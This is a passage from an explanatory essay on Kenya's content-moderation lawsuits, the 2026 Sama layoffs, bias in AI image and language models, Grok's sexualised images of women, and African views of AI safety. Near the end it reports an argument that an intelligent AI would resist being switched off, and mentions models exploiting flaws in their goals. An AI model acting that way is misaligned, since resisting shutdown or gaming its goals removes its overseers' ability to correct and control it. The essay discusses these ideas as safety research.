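An attempt at mediation failed in 2023. On 22 April 2026 the labour court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination over an affidavit, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute the affidavit's claim that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The case, which now has 187 petitioners, still had no hearing date. The Verge reported in May 2020 that Facebook had agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States who had sued in 2018. Motaung has already waited twice as long as they did without a trial, which supports Madung's argument as far as remedy is concerned.

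In another suit, reported in August 2026, thirty former Sama workers are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, from Meta and Sama over labelling work. According to Muthoni, the workers say they had to label sexual and violent material, some of it involving children, and then sign agreements never to talk about it. If they are right, workers were still exposed to the worst content after the move from moderation to labelling.

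### The 2026 layoffs

On 16 April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce, because Meta had ended a major contract. Most of them worked on that contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. In February, Sama workers had told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen people having sex and using the toilet in footage from Meta's glasses.

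The companies disagree about why the contract ended. Meta said Sama had not met its standards. Sama said it had always met them and had never been told otherwise, NDTV reported. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta acted because staff had spoken out. Meta had not addressed that allegation, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

Workers suffered both from the contract and from losing it. Their distress at losing these jobs shows that they had few alternatives, not that the jobs were good. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers around the time of the layoffs. Nine in ten worried about their future, and average earnings in the previous month were about $200. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, said that other employers do not value his experience. The sample was small and self-selected, but these answers undercut the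 politicians' promise that such work leads to something better.

The layoffs also complicate Madung's view that bad publicity makes companies behave better. Twitter responded to his research by removing accounts, but Meta ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish reports. Even if the timing was a coincidence, other workers may now hesitate to talk to journalists. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, published a proposal to make the industry less dependent on foreign clients by having the government buy data labelling and testing for its own digital systems from Nairobi firms. That would make demand steadier, but the state would also have to pay for decent conditions.

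### How much of this work is in Kenya

Kenya has only a small share of this labour. About 35,000 people worked in outsourcing there in 2025, according to *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) in the Malaysian newspaper *The Star*, which also cites a consultancy's view that the number could reach 100,000 within three or four years. Not all outsourcing workers moderate posts or label data. WageIndicator refers to millions of data workers worldwide, but doesn't say how it arrived at that number. If it is roughly right, Kenya has a few per cent of them at most.

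The premise is more plausible for the Global South as a whole. Muldoon and colleagues describe an industry in which workers mostly in poor and middle-income countries serve clients mostly in rich ones, with India and the Philippines established as outsourcing centres well before Kenya. But moderators also work in Europe and the United States, and the American settlement suggests that traumatic material is not limited to Nairobi. Kenya stands out for its low pay and the slow progress of the lawsuits.

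### Separate harms, separate remedies

Moderators protect users by removing dangerous posts, but are harmed by watching them. Madung's complaints about language imply that platforms should hire more Kikuyu and Luo speakers. This might make Kenyan users safer, but more Kenyans would spend their days watching killings. Unlike moderation, labelling footage from smart glasses does not benefit Kenyan users.

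The harm to workers depends on their terms of employment, including how long they view disturbing material, what care they receive and whether they can complain without losing their jobs. The remedy therefore has to come from labour law that covers the client as well as the contractor. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta has named Sama as the employer, while Sama says it complied with Kenyan law.

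Muldoon and colleagues favour laws in the clients' countries, such as Germany's Supply Chain Act of 2023, which allowed fines of up to 8 million euros. Such a law would still apply if a client moved its contract from Nairobi to Manila. It would do less for Kenyans working for subcontractors of Chinese AI firms, who are managed through WhatsApp groups. The Decoder says this practice makes it nearly impossible to hold anyone accountable.

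In the users' main lawsuit, which is in a different court, Abrham Meareg, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. Meareg's father was shot dead in Ethiopia in November 2021 after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to rebels. Among other things, the plaintiffs want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the languages and the context.

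In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) reports that the High Court agreed to hear their case because Sama was reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when they filed it in December 2022. Sama stopped that work three months later. Foreign users may find it harder to sue a company in Kenya if it has no moderators there, although the labour court's reasoning about advertising revenue might still help them.

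## AI systems and competing ideas of AI safety

Madung turned from social media to AI in his June 2025 interview with Hendrix. He said there had been little progress on AI safety. His first example was a test by a friend in Germany, who asked ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot on X, for pictures of children in Nairobi and of children in Berlin. The pictures showed the Nairobi children in tattered clothes and without shoes, while the Berlin children looked polished and happy.

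This is an anecdote. Madung didn't say how many pictures his friend generated or exactly what he typed, and image generators give a different result each time. But researchers who ran much larger tests found the same kind of bias.

### Pictures of poverty

For *GeoDiv* (2026), Basu, Singh and colleagues generated 160,000 pictures with four open image models. They asked for ten ordinary things, such as a house or a car, in each of 16 countries. Another AI model then rated the wealth in each picture from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury). Nigeria, India and Colombia scored low, and the United States, Britain and Japan scored high. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the pictures of Nigerian cars and paved in 85% of the American ones.

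Nigeria is poorer than the United States, so accurate pictures of the two countries would also show some difference in wealth. Basu and colleagues therefore measured how much the pictures of each country varied. Their score is (e^H − 1)/(n − 1), where H is the entropy of the ratings, which measures how evenly they are spread, and n is the number of possible ratings, in this case five. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same rating and 1 if all ratings are equally common. If 90% of the pictures of Nigerian houses got a 2 and the rest got a 3, the score would be about 0.1. None of the four models produced a wide range of wealth. By this standard, a picture of a barefoot child in Nairobi is misleading only if the model hardly ever produces any other kind.

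The study did not cover Kenya, ChatGPT, Grok or pictures of children. Basu and colleagues compared the automatic ratings with those of people from most of the countries studied and found fairly good agreement, but they could not recruit Nigerians.

Evidence from Uganda comes closer to Madung's example. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people judged AI pictures of their own countries. Ugandans saw only rural areas and poor people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One worried that such pictures would put off tourists. Swiss evaluators also found stereotypes, but thought they matched the idealised image Switzerland uses to attract visitors. Image models evidently stereotype rich countries too, though a stereotype of poverty is likely to do more damage.

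*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that when the prompt named no country, two models placed 99% of "beautiful" towns and cities in the West. For prompts such as "slum" and "underdeveloped area", one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced African places 37% of the time and Western ones 33%. Africa's absence from the attractive places was therefore more extreme than its share of the poor ones.

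Madung wants companies to clean up their training data, but some of the bias may come from a later step. Several commercial systems rewrite a user's prompt before passing it to the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) tests this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image and Google's Imagen. The researchers gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two other image models. Kangaroos and the outback were typical of the images of Australia only when the prompts had been rewritten. For India, the models added some stereotypes even with the original prompts. Companies may need to fix both the training data and the rewriting, but they can change the rewriting much faster than they can retrain a model.

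### Swahili and smaller languages

The shortage of African training data is easy to measure in text. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages in languages other than English. French accounts for about 7% of its documents, and all African languages together account for less than 0.5%.

They also compared models' scores on seven tasks in English with their average scores in 14 African languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 81 in English and 67 in the African languages, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 80 and 67. Gemma 2, an open Google model, did as well as GPT-4.1 in English but scored only 44 in the African languages. Its successor of the same size, Gemma 3, gained nine points in the African languages and none in English. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the gap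 may now be smaller.

Swahili speakers fare better than these averages suggest. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe leading models as strong in Swahili and Yoruba but patchy in other African languages, because developers start with the most widely spoken languages. The researchers' organisation, Sunbird AI in Uganda, adapted an open Chinese model to understand most Ugandan languages.

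In *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), a fairly small model adapted for African languages answered 79.2% of a set of Swahili mathematics problems correctly, compared with 68.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Part of that lead came from strict marking, which counted GPT-4o's answers as wrong if they included extra characters such as a dollar sign. Other researchers got GPT-4o to score 78.8% with prompts chosen to suit it. The two models are probably about equal on this task, which is still a good result for the smaller one.

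This pattern resembles content moderation, where Swahili speakers get better service than speakers of Kenya's other languages. The 14 languages that Azime and colleagues compared do not include Kikuyu or Luo. A model could also solve mathematics problems in Swahili without knowing why the word "madoadoa" frightened people in 2007, because these tests do not measure the knowledge of Kenyan civic life that Madung says the training data lacks.

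### Grok and the law

Madung was also concerned about deliberate abuse. He told Hendrix that people were using Grok and other AI tools to make politicians they disliked look feminine, and to undress well-known people, most of them women. He also criticised Grok's responses to users about South Africa.

He gave no figures for this abuse, but there is some evidence from neighbouring Uganda. The House Seshat, an African research institute, studied nearly a million social media posts from the second half of 2025, before Uganda's election. Its article in the Mail & Guardian, *Elections and power in the digital age* (2026), reports that Grok was especially popular with users under 25, and that prompts about women often produced nudity or sexualised pictures. It doesn't give the number of such pictures.

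The Standard's *How AI's weaponised algorithms amplify harm against women* reports the case of Whitney Sally Akinyi, a 19-year-old student at the University of Nairobi in Kenya. After she joined a WhatsApp discussion about women's rights, someone used AI to twist her words, and she now says little online.

A European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 instead makes it a crime to distribute another person's intimate or obscene image. A woman in Nairobi who relies on the Kenyan law first has to find whoever distributed the picture, and that person may be anonymous. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) says that Kenya is a leading developer of AI in the region but lacks regulation that responds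 to it.

Kenya's cybercrime law also illustrates Madung's fear that governments will use AI abuses to justify restricting speech. According to Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests*, the software engineer Rose Njeri faced charges under the law for building a tool that emailed objections to parliament's finance committee. Madung predicted to Hendrix that harmful uses would be "top of mind" when politicians regulated AI. A narrow ban like the European one would let Kenya respond to the abuse of women without giving officials new power over political speech.

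Madung's other example, pictures that feminise politicians, is harder to legislate against because the AI satire of President Ruto that he defends also ridicules powerful people.

Requiring labels on AI-generated media would restrict speech less than banning some kinds of picture. Kenya's information ministry has called for compulsory labels, according to *Transparency is a Double‐Edged Sword* (Zhang, Mudavadi and Zhou, 2026). The researchers interviewed 94 Kenyans, including journalists, influencers and policymakers, and found broad support for disclosing the use of AI in news, though many of the journalists feared that a label would make readers distrust accurate reporting. Labels would also do little about anonymous abuse, since someone who makes a fake nude picture is unlikely to label it.

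### Kenya's heavy use of ChatGPT

Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 42.1% of Kenyan internet users use tools such as ChatGPT, which they say is a higher share than in the United States, China or Britain. The share of all Kenyans is lower. If only a quarter of them were online, as the 2019 census suggested, about one Kenyan in ten would use these tools. Internet access has grown since then, so the real share is probably higher.

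Kenyans use ChatGPT by choice, so its popularity is some evidence that they find it useful. A more specific example is Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot from the protests against the 2024 finance bill. According to Global Voices, it answered questions about individual clauses, such as how a rise in value-added tax would affect fuel prices, and gave out the contact details of members of parliament. Its developer later added a parliamentary committee's report on the bill because, he said, "reading 300 pages is a lot of work". Other activists used ChatGPT to turn the bill's legal language into short explanations for WhatsApp and text messages.

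Finance Bill GPT also suggests a partial answer to Madung's complaint about training data. Its developer supplied the Kenyan documents himself, so the underlying model didn't need to have learned about the bill in training. This works well for a published bill, but it would be much harder to supply the history behind an ethnic insult. Most people who ask ChatGPT a question also don't attach documents.

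AI also exposed Kenyans to harm during the protests. Global Voices reports that government supporters used it to fabricate pictures of protesters with foreign flags and to put opposition leaders' faces into fake videos. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa told Hendrix that Kenya's foreign ministry had twice published AI-generated disinformation, and that members of the public had pointed it out.

Even the helpful tools carry risks. Another chatbot, Corrupt Politicians GPT, compiled corruption allegations against any official a user named. Global Voices calls the chatbot's answers verified but mentions no test of their accuracy, and an invented allegation could have harmed an innocent person. Heavy use increases both the benefits and the number of people who see any such errors, and the 42.1% figure doesn't measure which effect is larger.

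### What Madung means by AI safety

In the interview with Hendrix, Madung uses "AI safety" to mean preventing biased output and abuse. He doesn't discuss whether people could lose control of AI systems or whether AI could cause human extinction, so he doesn't argue that these risks are exaggerated or that attention to them harms Kenya.

Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, criticises the AI safety field's priorities in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help make a biological weapon. Deployment risks depend on who uses the system and where. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and welfare software whose decisions nobody can appeal.

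Madung argues that a model can pass every safety test for advanced systems and still cause harm in a country with weaker institutions. A company's transparency report, for instance, is useful only where a court, a regulator or a newspaper can act on it. Madung also cites a United Nations scientific panel that found cases of AI translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Such a mistake could kill a patient, but a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons would not detect it.

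Orembo calls the worries about advanced models legitimate and wants safety work to cover more. She weakens her case when she describes deployment risks as "existential" because of their "slow violence". An unfair credit score can ruin a family, but it is a different kind of harm from the death of a large part of the population. Using one word for both makes it harder to decide how much money and attention each should get.

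Other African researchers have started from similar evidence. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) cites two election cases from *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 report by the Global Center on AI Governance. In Kenya in 2022, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. In Ghana, people tried to use generative AI to influence the presidential election.

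### What counts as a catastrophe

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) still focus on catastrophe but define it differently. They count a harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs a country 5% of its gross domestic product. Anthropic and OpenAI set a similar casualty threshold in their safety policies, but their economic threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, wherever the damage occurs.

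The table compares the 5% threshold with a $200 billion loss, the example Ireri and colleagues use. The GDP figures for Kenya and Britain are also theirs, and the US figure is a round number.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |
| United States | about $30 trillion | about $1.5 trillion | 0.7% |

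A $6.5 billion disaster would cost Kenya the equivalent of about two-thirds of its foreign reserves, but it would fall far below the companies' threshold for catastrophic economic loss. AI could destroy more than Kenya's entire annual output without reaching that threshold.

The relative threshold has the opposite effect in the United States, where a $200 billion loss counts under the companies' policies but is far below 5% of GDP. A company that switched entirely to the relative threshold would therefore become less strict about damage at home. It could avoid this by counting any loss that crossed either threshold. In very small economies, the 5% threshold may be too low. For São Tomé and Príncipe it is about $40 million, which a single large fraud might exceed.

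Ireri and colleagues also note that laws in California and New York set the economic threshold at $1 billion, less than 1% of Kenya's GDP. A loss of $6.5 billion would exceed that threshold, so the objection about small economies applies mainly to the companies' own policies.

Ireri and colleagues write that hundreds of people killed or gravely injured within weeks would also qualify. Violence on the scale that followed Kenya's 2007 election would meet that standard, but the harm must also be sudden and must be something that would not have happened without advanced AI. That last condition would be hard to prove for election violence, since Kenya suffered it in 2007 without AI. The requirement that harm be sudden excludes Orembo's slow harms, and biased pictures of Nairobi would not count either.

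Still, some of what Madung has studied could fall within their definition. For countries in conflict, they propose testing whether a model will write incitement that is tailored to local ethnic divisions and could set off mass violence. Madung found ethnic incitement on TikTok, and a model that could quickly write similar material in any Kenyan language might make this familiar abuse catastrophic.

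### Would a catastrophe reach Kenya?

*AI risk in Africa*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one argument for worrying about loss of control. A system can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent system would have a reason to prevent this. If it could also build a more intelligent version of itself, people might be unable to keep up. This argument doesn't depend on where the developers or the victims live.

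Ireri and colleagues, several of whom work at ILINA, an African research programme, reach a similar conclusion about misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. They found no causes specific to Africa, because developers everywhere use the same training methods and designs. A model that exploits a flaw in its goal will do so "in Lagos or London". But African conditions could expose a fault that testers elsewhere had missed, and the consequences could be worse where hospitals are short of staff and electricity.

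Kenyans would not escape a global disaster, and Kenya has less money to recover from a smaller one, which undercuts the idea that preventing catastrophe is a Western luxury. Whether a risk is real doesn't depend on who noticed it first, and the concern is not exclusively Western. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An opinion piece in The Standard raised the fear of extinction with Kenyan readers, though it relied on two Western scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis.

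Iluobe and Selvan think African governments pay too little attention to this risk. They read 35 official statements and the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. All of the strategies strongly emphasised development. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy, among the more careful, lists platform power and foreign control of data as problems. But Iluobe and Selvan found little in any of the documents about the dangers of increasingly capable systems.

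A Kenyan official could reply that this is a sensible division of labour. Kenya doesn't build the most advanced models and can't stop an American or Chinese company from training one, but it can regulate a lender that uses a biased credit score. Iluobe and Selvan answer that a few countries are now writing the international rules, which will be hard to change later. This is a good reason for Kenya to join the negotiations, but it doesn't show that Kenya should move much of its limited budget away from harms it can address alone.

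Orembo notes that Kenya already belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and Iluobe and Selvan report that only one African country takes part. In 2025 the network ran joint safety tests in ten languages, including Swahili. Models' safeguards are generally weaker in languages with little training data, so such tests matter both to people worried about bias and to those worried about catastrophe.

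Membership doesn't give Kenyan researchers the means to run many tests of their own. According to a Brookings essay, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, cost the equivalent of 75% of Kenya's GDP per person. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, told the essay's author that companies were sceptical when he asked for access to their models. Orembo favours a regional institute under the African Union that would share scarce experts among countries. The institute could use the same staff and computers to test for medical mistranslations and ethnic incitement.
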